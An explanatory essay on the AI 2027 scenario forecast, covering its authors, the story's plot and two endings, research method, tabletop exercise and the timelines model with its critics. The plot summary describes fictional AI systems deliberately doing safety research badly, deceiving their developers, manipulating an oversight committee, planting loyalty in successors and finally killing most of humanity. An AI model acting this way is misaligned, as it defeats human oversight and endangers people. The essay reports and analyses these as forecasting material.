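# AI 2027: a forecasting group's scenario as public communication

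## The group behind AI 2027 and the story it tells

*AI 2027* is a story about the near future of artificial intelligence, told month by month from the middle of 2025 and then year by year to 2030. The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit in the United States, published it on 3 April 2025. In the story, an American company automates its own AI research during 2027, loses the ability to check what its systems are doing, and has to decide whether to stop. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, it stops long enough to regain control, and most people end up safe and much richer. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had.

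Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at every intellectual task. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals other than those its makers intended. Misalignment can be hard to spot because a system with the wrong goals may still behave well while that serves its goals. Much of the plot depends on this difficulty.

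AI 2027 is a scenario forecast, a single detailed story of the future that its authors build step by step from what they think is most likely to happen next. This differs from a probability estimate, because the whole story can be improbable even if each step is the most likely one. The authors acknowledge that it is one of many possible futures.

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. The most likely year is the mode of a forecast, while the median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving in 2025, 8% in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the chances don't add up to half until 2029, so the median is 2029. Kokotajlo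 and colleagues explained the difference between their mode and medians on the website in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and the 2021 post

AI 2027 goes back to a blog post that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote in August 2021. "What 2026 Looks Like" sketched how AI would develop over the following five years. Kokotajlo promised a sequel on 2027 and beyond.

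The post's predictions have held up well. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it with four hits: chain-of-thought (models writing out their reasoning before they answer), inference scaling (using more computing power when a model runs to get better answers), sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs that cost $100 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander goes through the misses. Kokotajlo guessed that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen.

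So the export controls belong on both lists, because the post predicted the right event at the wrong time. In both timing errors, events happened sooner than Kokotajlo expected, and the outright miss concerned society's use of the technology, not the technology itself. Three misses are a small sample, though, and Alexander, who picked them, was by then a volunteer on Kokotajlo's team. He also overstates the post's foresight a little by dating it two years before ChatGPT, when the gap was about fifteen months. Collier (2026), who was outside the team, went back over the post with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and reached much the same verdict, calling the predictions "frighteningly accurate".

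This record counts somewhat in favour of AI 2027, but less than one might think. The 2021 post covered years in which people did the research and AI steadily improved. AI 2027 depends on what happens once AI does the research, and nobody has a track record of forecasting that. The forecasters partly concede this. They call their forecast up to the end of 2026 substantially more grounded than the rest, since that part mostly extends existing trends, and they think the pace they describe for 2027 could be off by a factor of five in either direction.

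The sequel didn't appear on schedule because OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the post, and the job limited what he could say in public. According to *AI 2027*, an article in the Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin that draws on his TIME profile, he started in 2022 as a governance researcher and worked on scenario planning. He resigned two years later.

According to an unsigned wiki entry, *AI Futures Project*, his reason was that OpenAI was putting rapid product development ahead of safety. The entry isn't a strong source (it dates his hiring to around 2023, a year late), but the explanation fits what he did next. In June 2024 he and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", demanding stronger protection for whistleblowers and more openness from the leading AI companies.

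When he left, he also refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Industriemagazin reports that, by his own account, the refusal could have cost him about $2 million in equity. The wiki entry says he forfeited the equity, which is a stronger claim. Either way, he risked a large sum to be able to speak, which is good evidence that he believes what he says about AI, but not evidence that he is right.

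### The AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after breaking with OpenAI, to write the sequel he had promised. Work on the scenario began in the summer of 2024, and Alexander joined that October. The organisation's legal name is AI Futures Project Inc, formerly Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc. It is a charity under US tax law, according to the wiki entry, and is funded by donations.

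It was a very small outfit for the attention it went on to get. AI Futures Project's *About Us* lists five staff:

- Kokotajlo, as executive director, oversees the research and the policy recommendations.
- Eli Lifland works on forecasts of AI capabilities. He ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting programme at the research institute RAND, and co-founded Sage, which builds interactive explainers about AI.
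- Thomas Larsen studies the goals and effects of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. He founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and earlier did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- Romeo Dean forecasts the production and use of AI chips. He was finishing a computer science master's degree at Harvard when the scenario came out.
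- Jonas Vollmer ran communications and operations. He also helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund and philanthropic foundation, and co-founded the Center on Long-Term Risk, an AI safety nonprofit.

Alexander, the best-known writer among them, volunteered to turn the researchers' drafts into something people would enjoy reading. Lightcone Infrastructure, another nonprofit, designed and built the website.

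Nearly everyone on this list came from the AI safety world, where the idea that advanced AI might kill everybody is familiar and respectable, so the group was not a neutral panel that became alarmed after looking at the evidence. Vollmer's fund also invested early in Anthropic, one of the companies in the real race to build AGI. That gives him a financial interest in the industry's success, which sits oddly with a story in which that success goes so badly.

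The group doesn't claim neutrality about outcomes. Its launch post, AI Futures Project's *Our first project*, gives its mission as helping AGI go well, mainly through forecasts, and adds that it might also write about what should be done. (It did so in July 2026, with a second scenario, AI 2040: Plan A.)

Less information is available about the group's funding. The group invites donations on its website without giving sums or naming donors. The wiki entry lists an $80,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the fortune of the investor Jaan Tallinn. For September 2025, it lists another $1.44 million from the same fund and $3.05 million from private donors. These figures lack confirmation from the fund, and the entry has errors elsewhere, so they are provisional. If they are roughly right, the group received most of the money after AI 2027 had made it famous.

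### The plot up to October 2027

The story centres on OpenBrain, a company the authors invented to avoid singling out a real one. Its American rivals trail it by three to nine months. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also fictional.

In mid-2025 the first AI agents reach the public, and they are clumsy and expensive. By the end of that year OpenBrain is building the largest datacentres in history and has chosen to train its models above all to help with AI research. That choice drives the rest of the story, because the more research OpenBrain can hand to AI, the sooner the next model arrives, and that model can take on still more.

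The authors track this loop with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research moves with AI help than without it. With a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. The number covers only better algorithms. The authors attribute about half of ordinary AI progress to algorithms and the other half to more computing power, which AI labour doesn't speed up, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster. These are the values that Kokotajlo and colleagues give for OpenBrain:

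| Date in the story | Leading system | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

Through 2026 the story stays close to ordinary life. Agent-1 knows more facts than any person and writes code very fast, but it needs careful management and does badly at long tasks. Junior programmers struggle to find work, the stock market rises 30%, and 10,000 people march against AI in Washington. China holds only about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power. In mid-2026 its leader starts to nationalise the country's AI research and to gather its chips in one secure zone beside a nuclear power plant.

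Agent-2 arrives in January 2027, and OpenBrain keeps training it and updates it every day. The safety team finds that it might be able to break out of the company, copy itself onto other servers and evade detection, but their tests can't show whether it would try. OpenBrain keeps the model secret from the public, but Chinese spies have been inside the company for years. In February they steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They use an insider's credentials to copy the file in 25 pieces from 25 servers in less than two hours. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. These do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

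In March OpenBrain develops Agent-3, an AI that does the coding work of an AI company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply. AI 2027 calls this milestone a superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Research speeds up only fourfold, because coding was not the only thing limiting it.

One of the advances behind Agent-3 is that it reasons in long strings of numbers, which AI 2027 calls "neuralese", instead of the written English that models of 2025 use. People can't read neuralese, so from here on OpenBrain's staff have to judge their systems mostly by behaviour. During training Agent-3 fabricates data less and less often, and the researchers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. AI 2027 acknowledges that its story relies on neuralese. It says that misalignment will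 be much easier to notice, and the outlook better, if the first AIs to automate research still think in English that mostly reflects their actual reasoning.

By June most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute usefully. In July the company announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper version, Agent-3-mini. In August the White House draws up plans to seize the datacentres of OpenBrain's American competitors, and asks the Pentagon for options to strike Chinese ones.

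Agent-4 follows in September. A single copy does better AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 of them at about fifty times human speed. Agent-4 is also misaligned. AI 2027 explains that training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and OpenBrain could check a model's honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so Agent-4 ended up with whatever goals scored best. Its goals are to succeed at tasks and push AI research forward, and it treats the company's rules roughly as a hard-nosed chief executive treats regulation. OpenBrain has asked it to design a successor, Agent-5, and it sets out to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

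The company finds evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving it, but no proof. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better at some safety research, which suggests Agent-4 had been deliberately doing that work badly. Tools that read its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, but the company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

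In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Amid the uproar the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials to run OpenBrain jointly, and the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The scenario's two endings branch from this vote, which is 6–4 in both.

### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-5 is in use by November and superintelligent by the end of the year. It gives excellent advice, makes itself indispensable to officials, and arranges for the committee to see reassuring evidence, all without escaping or rebelling. The group deliberately kept this part mundane and thinks the story would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

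The economy booms in 2028, and the United States and China hand their militaries over to AI, each frightened of the other's. In 2029 the two countries' AIs propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. The governments are delighted, but the deal is a bargain between two misaligned AIs, and Consensus-1 serves those AIs. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its expanding factories, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in major cities and kills nearly everyone.

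In the slowdown ending, the committee votes the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, and questions the copies in isolation. The copies contradict one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English again but is a weaker researcher, speeding up research 20-fold compared with the 70-fold Agent-4 had reached. To protect the country's lead, the government closes the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%.

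The aligned Safer-2 appears in January 2028, followed in April by the superintelligent Safer-4. That July, DeepCent's misaligned system secretly betrays its government in exchange for a share of the resources in space, and the United States and China sign a treaty that ends the arms race. Within a couple of years there are cures for many diseases and a basic income generous enough to end poverty. In 2030, protests and an AI-assisted coup bring down the Chinese government, and a world government forms, branded as the United Nations but controlled by the United States.

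The authors say that they don't endorse many of the choices in this ending, and that it rests on optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers could align such systems. Another problem is that the AI obeys the Oversight Committee, by then made up of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Voters never chose most of its members. In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls the result "technofeudalism" and describes the ruling group as too divided to be a crushing dictatorship.

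In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues ask whether the committee would ever give its power back, and leave the answer open. Members who want to share power might alert Congress, and control might spread from there to the public. Or a faction might purge the others and keep control for good, with a superintelligent adviser advising it on the safest and least visible methods. They think the struggle would probably be over by 2028, two years before the story ends, and that by 2030 the committee's members would know whether their power was secure, even if nobody outside did.

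## How the scenario was researched, written and presented

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time. Starting from the present day, they described what they expected up to the middle of 2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next until the story reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. On the website, they mention doing this once, but in the introduction to the PDF edition, they say they did it many times before they had a version they found plausible. They also say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending.

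Alexander dates the start of the project to the summer of 2024, but Lifland gave January 2024 in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, a podcast conversation (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025). Lifland's date is probably more accurate for the first drafts, since he worked on them and Alexander joined later. If it is right, the drafting began before Kokotajlo left OpenAI.

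### Drafting and redrafting

Kokotajlo had used the same method for his 2021 post. On the day AI 2027 came out, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that he had also written a chapter of that post on 2027, the year AI 2027 mostly covers. He said AI was starting to automate its own research at that point in the draft, and he found the result so confusing and uncertain that he deleted the chapter.

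Alexander told Patel that the scenario was a "giant, giant spreadsheet" when he first read it. Even so, it made an arms race with China feel concrete to him, after more than a decade of thinking about AI.

The case for working in this much detail is that it exposes contradictions. Kokotajlo told Frazier and colleagues that many people, himself included, find that their expectations don't fit together once they write them out. He and Lifland had run sessions in which participants spent a couple of hours writing their own history of the next few decades. Several listed the advances they expected soon, skipped fifteen years ahead to superintelligence, then realised that the gap shouldn't be so long after all that progress and moved their forecasts earlier. Finding a contradiction is useful, but it doesn't show which belief was wrong. These participants could just as well have decided that they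 had been too optimistic about the next few years.

The further the story gets from the present, the more its numbers depend on analogy. For example, superintelligent AI converts the economy to robots in about a year. Kokotajlo explained the reasoning to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast. The group began with the Second World War, when converted American car factories raised aircraft production by orders of magnitude, and asked how much faster superintelligent managers would do this. Kokotajlo argues that the best industrialists are much faster than ordinary good ones, which suggests that people aren't close to any hard limit. If Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as his leading rivals, a superintelligence should manage at least twice Musk's speed. From this the group guessed about five times faster overall. The argument gives some reason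 to expect a speed-up but no reason to choose five over three or twenty, and Kokotajlo admits that they were guessing.

The authors wrote the race ending first. They then wrote the slowdown ending from roughly the same premises, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, and it took them several attempts. They weren't sure how relations between the United States and China should go in that version, so they sent a document on the question to people with some expertise. Kokotajlo told Frazier and colleagues that, with unlimited time, the authors would have portrayed a spread of futures.

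The group reached the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next. For the slowdown ending, they chose the kind of outcome in advance and looked for a plausible route to it. Nothing in this process supports treating the endings as equally likely results of one close vote, though a reader who sees them side by side could easily do so.

### The tabletop exercise

The group also used a tabletop exercise in which participants play the roles of companies, governments and AI systems. Kokotajlo says they built it basically for themselves, to get ideas for the story, and were surprised when it became popular.

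The role-playing exercise starts in the scenario's April 2027. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, China has stolen its weights and is running its own copy, and research is speeding up on both sides. The AI Futures Project chose this date because it is the last point that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They think governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before someone automates research engineering, that no AGI company will soon have security good enough to keep China out, and that the race is getting tighter. After April 2027 they expect governments to consider extreme moves. Trend lines are not much help in guessing which ones, so the group had people play the roles and watched what they did.

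A session takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 players. The AI researcher Steven Adler describes one with a dozen people, whose roles included the US president, a chief of staff and the entire AI safety community. A facilitator from the group ran it in thirty-minute rounds, each covering a few months. Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. He got an AI that wasn't evil but had to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Where possible, the group matched players to roles they knew. Lifland says people who had worked in government played the US government, and technical experts often played the AIs.

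Sessions vary, but most end with the development of superintelligence, and all include cyberattacks. Sometimes the governments pay too little attention and the leading company ends up with the power, and sometimes China invades Taiwan. A few sessions have escalated to a third world war. Dice decide whether the AI follows human intentions or is misaligned, and both have happened. The group gives no figures for how often any of these outcomes occur.

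The published story shares much with these games, including the cyberattacks and the military build-up around Taiwan, but it is calmer than some of them. Kokotajlo told Frazier and colleagues that the story could very easily have led to war, although both endings have a deal instead.

The exercise can't test the scenario's most disputed claim, how fast AI improves, because the AI's abilities grow at the rate the group forecast, whatever the players think of it. The group could learn how people might behave if that forecast were right. Even that evidence is limited, because players make months of policy in half an hour and a human plays the superintelligence. Adler says his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. He also played after the scenario came out, so the sessions that informed the text may have run a little differently.

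### Reviewers and outside forecasters

The group's own figures for this work vary:

| Date of the figure | Exercises | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2025, launch text | about 25 | over 100 people gave feedback |
| 15 April 2025, Lifland on the podcast | about 30 | over 100 commented, and hundreds received a draft |
| Undated, About page | "more than a dozen" informed the scenario, and over 30 run in total | hundreds |

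These figures conflict less than they first appear to. The number of exercises probably rose as the group kept running them, and the "more than a dozen" on the About page may be older wording or may count only the sessions that shaped the text. Lifland's distinction between receiving a draft and commenting on it probably explains the different reviewer counts, so the safer claim is that somewhat more than a hundred people gave feedback. If nobody played twice, 25 sessions of 8 to 14 people would mean 200 to 350 players. SHRM, the American association for human-resources professionals, gives "200+" in a directory entry.

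Nearly eighty reviewers agreed to be named on the website, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of current AI. Adler is also listed, so his account of the exercise comes from someone already friendly to the project. Being listed doesn't mean a reviewer agrees with the scenario, and even Bengio's endorsement on the front page is modest. He recommends the scenario as a way to notice important questions, and adds that nobody has a crystal ball.

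The commenters' expertise was uneven across subjects. According to the launch text, they included dozens of experts in both AI governance and technical AI work, but Lifland says that many had a technical background and that the group also had "some people with policy". The authors held whiteboard sessions with experts on particular parts of the story too. Much of the story after April 2027 concerns presidents, spies and treaties, so the political review should have been at least as thorough as the technical review, but it probably wasn't.

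The most useful outside check came from FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose forecasters made their own estimates for the research behind the story. According to Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025), in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, the company co-wrote the forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive. It also estimated how long a company would then need to build an automated AI researcher, and how long after that to build one substantially better than any human. Finally, it worked out the most likely way for a leading AI company to reach $100 billion in revenue by mid-2027, which is needed to pay for the datacentres in the story.

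FutureSearch expected all of this to happen much later than in the scenario, if it happened at all. Schwarz and colleagues doubt that AI can speed up research so much when experiments take weeks or months. They also doubt that companies earning money from consumers would devote most of their resources to AI for internal use. To its credit, the AI 2027 group included forecasts from people who disagreed with it, but the scenario kept the earlier dates.

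Schwarz and colleagues think government intervention before AI becomes dangerous might be the most important consideration of all, and they say the AI 2027 team decided not to consider it "for the sake of the narrative". The scenario does include plenty of government action after that point. Schwarz and colleagues were collaborators who disagreed with the result, and the team might describe the decision differently. If Schwarz and colleagues are right, though, the need to tell a good story affected the forecast as well as the prose.

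### From drafts to website

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean wrote the content of the scenario and both endings. Dean concentrated on computing power and security and interviewed specialists in both. Vollmer gave feedback and helped run the exercises. Alexander rewrote the text, and according to the website "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours", though he says in Astral Codex Ten that he can't take credit for the forecast, or even for most of the writing.

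Three people at Lightcone Infrastructure, Oliver Habryka, Rafe Kennedy and Raymond Arnold, designed and built the site. In a fundraising post in December 2025, Lightcone credited itself with about 30% of the scenario's impact and the AI Futures team and Alexander with the other 70%. Lightcone had a reason to overstate its share because it was asking for donations, but the estimate isn't absurd, and Lightcone says other teams have since asked it for similar websites. In the same post, Lightcone said the scenario's timelines were too short, so the site's designers were promoting a forecast they didn't fully share.

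The site's most distinctive feature is a chart beside the text that updates as the reader scrolls. It shows the state of the world at that point in the story, including the progress multiplier. Kokotajlo told Patel that gadgets like this were part of the reason for making a website. The chart makes acceleration easy to see, because the numbers begin to rise much faster while the dates advance by only a month at a time. It also makes guesses look like measurements. The PDF has a small version of the chart at the start of each chapter.

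The invented company names, OpenBrain and DeepCent, spare real firms and let a reader think about the position such a company is in instead of the character of a particular chief executive. The real counterparts are still easy to identify. AI 2027 names DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba as the sort of company that DeepCent stands for, and Schwarz and colleagues call OpenAI the leading contender to be OpenBrain. An early chart presents OpenBrain's Agent-1 as the next point on a curve of training computation that includes two real OpenAI models, GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations and Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷, which is 200 times as many.

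Footnotes keep the story readable while giving specialists something to check. The main text describes the AI agents of mid-2025 as impressive but unreliable, and a note predicts that they will score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. OpenAI's Operator scored 38% on it, and a typical skilled person scores about 70%. The predicted score is much easier to prove wrong than the word "unreliable". The notes also contain much of the authors' doubt. In one, they admit that their account of how an AI acquires goals includes speculation and that the whole subject is "terribly controversial and confusing", though the main text is written confidently. Anyone who listens to the audio version while running, as Frazier did for part of it, misses both the notes and the chart. Kokotajlo told him that the website was the best way to read the scenario.

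Behind the story are five research supplements, all dated 3 April 2025. SHRM lists their authors:

| Supplement | Authors | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Romeo Dean | How much computing power will AI companies have, and how will they pay for it? |
| Timelines | Nikola Jurkovic, Eli Lifland | When will the first superhuman coder arrive? |
| Takeoff | Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland | How quickly does AI get from there to superintelligence? |
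| AI goals | Daniel Kokotajlo | What will future AI agents want? |
| Security | Romeo Dean | Could China steal an American company's model? |

Alexander calls this research the group's receipts, and it does set AI 2027 apart from most stories about the future. However, Jurkovic is the only listed author from outside the core team, so the supplements mostly explain the authors' reasoning in more detail and do little to confirm it independently. They do give critics specific reasoning to dispute. Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, told the *New York Times* that the forecast didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. Frazier put this criticism to Kokotajlo, who asked whether anyone could point to anything "remotely as good" and encouraged critics to write their own scenarios. The lack of a better scenario isn't evidence for this one. Kokotajlo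 also gave a better answer, that the reasoning was on the website for anybody to examine.

### The stated aim

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their goal is predictive accuracy and that AI 2027 is "not a recommendation or exhortation". They call the task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but with even less history to learn from. They still think it is worth trying, much as the US military finds it useful to game out a war over Taiwan. They say that writing out the whole picture raises questions they had missed, and that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right.

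The authors also had other aims for the scenario. Alexander told Patel that the easy part was to have any concrete story that took readers from the chatbots of 2025 to superintelligence without an unexplained leap, and that the hard part was to be right. Lifland hoped that people would feel "on a gut level" how important the subject was. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that part of the motivation was to "wake up the world" to what AI companies were trying to build.

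A forecast can be honest and also be meant as a warning, as a hurricane forecast is. Still, someone who wants to warn people has a reason to prefer the more alarming of two roughly equal guesses, and it is hard for forecasters to be sure they haven't done this. The authors' best protection was to show drafts to people who disagreed with them, which they did on a large scale.

The team also tried to keep advice separate from prediction. In a 2025 question session on Astral Codex Ten, a reader worried that "mere prediction" wouldn't be enough, because most people the reader knew who took the scenario seriously had responded with despair. A team member replied that one of their next projects would be a "playbook" of recommendations for governments and AI companies.

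## The timelines model and what its critics found

Most of the technical argument about AI 2027 has concerned one of its five research supplements, the forecast of when AI will be able to do an AI company's coding. In the story this happens in March 2027, and the rest of the plot follows from it. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates the date in two ways, and FutureSearch's forecasters made their own estimates for the second. Nikola Jurkovic was then at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. The forecast relies heavily on METR's measurements.

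Lifland and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder as an AI that finishes coding tasks thirty times faster than a company's best engineer. Using 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run thirty copies at that speed for each of its human research engineers. The tasks include building experiments but not choosing which ones to run, so an AI could meet the definition and still have poor judgement about research. Both forecasters nevertheless expect the first superhuman coder to have at least the judgement of a typical researcher at a leading company.

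### METR's time horizon

METR measures an AI by the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes. METR has people do a set of mostly software tasks, times those who succeed, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. Current systems succeed less often as the tasks get longer. An 80% time horizon of 15 minutes means that a system succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The 50% horizon, which requires success only half the time, is about five times longer.

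When Lifland and Jurkovic made their forecast, the best public system was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but about every three and a half months from 2024 on. The faster rate is based on few data points.

Going from these tests to a real job takes some guesswork. The tasks have clear instructions and a way to check the answer. The people METR timed were competent but not always experts, and they were new to the code. Lifland thinks an AI that could do real six-month projects could probably replace a company's coders. Because METR's tests are easier than real work, he thinks such an AI would score a horizon of about ten years on them. He gives an 80% chance that the answer is between one month and 1,200 years. Jurkovic's guess is a month and a half. These figures are in working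 time, with 160 hours in a month and 2,000 in a year.

### Extending the trend

The first method extends METR's trend until it reaches the required horizon. If the horizon starts at H₀, has to reach H, and doubles every D months, then

n = log₂(H ÷ H₀)

is the number of doublings needed, and the wait is n × D months. Lifland and Jurkovic set D at 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run and recent rates, with an interval of 2.5 to 9 months. They add about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and take off about one month because companies have better systems in-house than they release.

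Lifland gave only a 45% chance to steady doubling, and Jurkovic 50%. Both put 10% on the doublings getting slower. The rest, 45% for Lifland and 40% for Jurkovic, went to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In that case the first doubling takes D months, the second 0.9D, the third 0.81D, and so on. The total for n doublings is

10 × D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

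As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time for the doublings approaches 10D but never exceeds it. With D at 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029.

The table works this through for both forecasters' middle values. The last row is a thought experiment that critics of the model used.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Months, steady doubling | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
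|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 9.9 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years (Lifland) | 52.1 | 234 | just under 45 |

Lifland's requirement is 83 times as long as Jurkovic's, but reaching it takes only eight more months in the superexponential case and more than two more years with steady doubling. The choice of curve therefore matters more than the choice of requirement, although the requirement is more obviously uncertain.

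With these middle values, steady doubling doesn't lead to a superhuman coder in 2027 for either forecaster. Even the superexponential curve leads to one only in the last months of 2027 for Jurkovic, after the adjustments, and in 2028 for Lifland. The model's dates are earlier because it also assumes that AI speeds up AI research along the way. The progress multiplier starts at about 1.1 and rises smoothly to 5.5 (Jurkovic) or 8.5 (Lifland) by the time the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland and Jurkovic apply this speed-up to all three growth patterns, so even the "exponential" case accelerates over calendar time.

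A computer program then draws a random value for each uncertain input from its range, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. Lifland's median was August 2027, with an interval from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027, with an interval ending in 2033.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gives more weight to the second method because it is meant to list what a good test score leaves out. It starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR also made. People given eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic call the benchmark saturated at 1.5, which they think is about what the best human would average. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, guessed that scores would level off at around 2.0, and got a saturation date in 2026. Jurkovic then chose a range of August 2025 to November 2026,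 and Lifland chose September 2025 to the start of 2031.

The forecasters estimate how many months it would take, at 2024's pace of progress, to cross each gap that remains after saturation. They define each milestone to be harder than the last, so they can add the gaps together.

| Gap | What the AI must newly be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
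| Engineering complexity | Work across more than 500,000 lines of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AGI companies do | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run thirty times as many agents as engineers, each thirty times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
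| Everything else | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch's forecasters were more optimistic than Lifland about the time horizon, the only gap with a long measured trend behind it. They were much more pessimistic about the other gaps, which they estimated would take 62 months combined, compared with his 24.5. Their largest single estimate, 18.3 months, was for learning to work without ready-made feedback. They doubted that AI would soon plan as well as people do when its work is hard to check, and thought it would need memory to keep track of many colleagues' changing wants. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to vague ones, which no benchmark had settled.

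Lifland was open about how rough these numbers were. For the feedback-loops gap, he guessed three ranges, multiplied them together with the help of OpenAI's o3-mini, and got 0.8 to 45 months, a more than fiftyfold range that seemed about right to him. In December 2025 he also admitted that he had reasoned wrongly about cost and speed. With that error corrected, his two sources of data pointed to 0.7 and 1.9 years, rather than the just under seven months he had used.

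Finally, the program shortens the total time to account for AI's help with research. It then slows progress from about 2028, on the assumption that companies can't keep increasing their spending and staff as fast. Each forecaster also gave an overall estimate that allowed for factors outside both methods, such as wars, recessions and government action.

| April 2025 forecast of the first superhuman coder: median year (80% interval) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
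|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| Overall view | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

All the overall medians are later than March 2027, although 2027 was among the most likely single years in every run of the model.

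### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models", based on a close reading of the supplement and its code. Most of the critique addressed the April version of the model. Lifland had already revised that version in response to earlier comments, many from a reader called Peter Johnson, but he hadn't announced the change. The revision moved his medians to February 2029 for the first method and March 2030 for the second. The largest change was a better account of diminishing returns, meaning that each further advance in software tends to take more research than the last.

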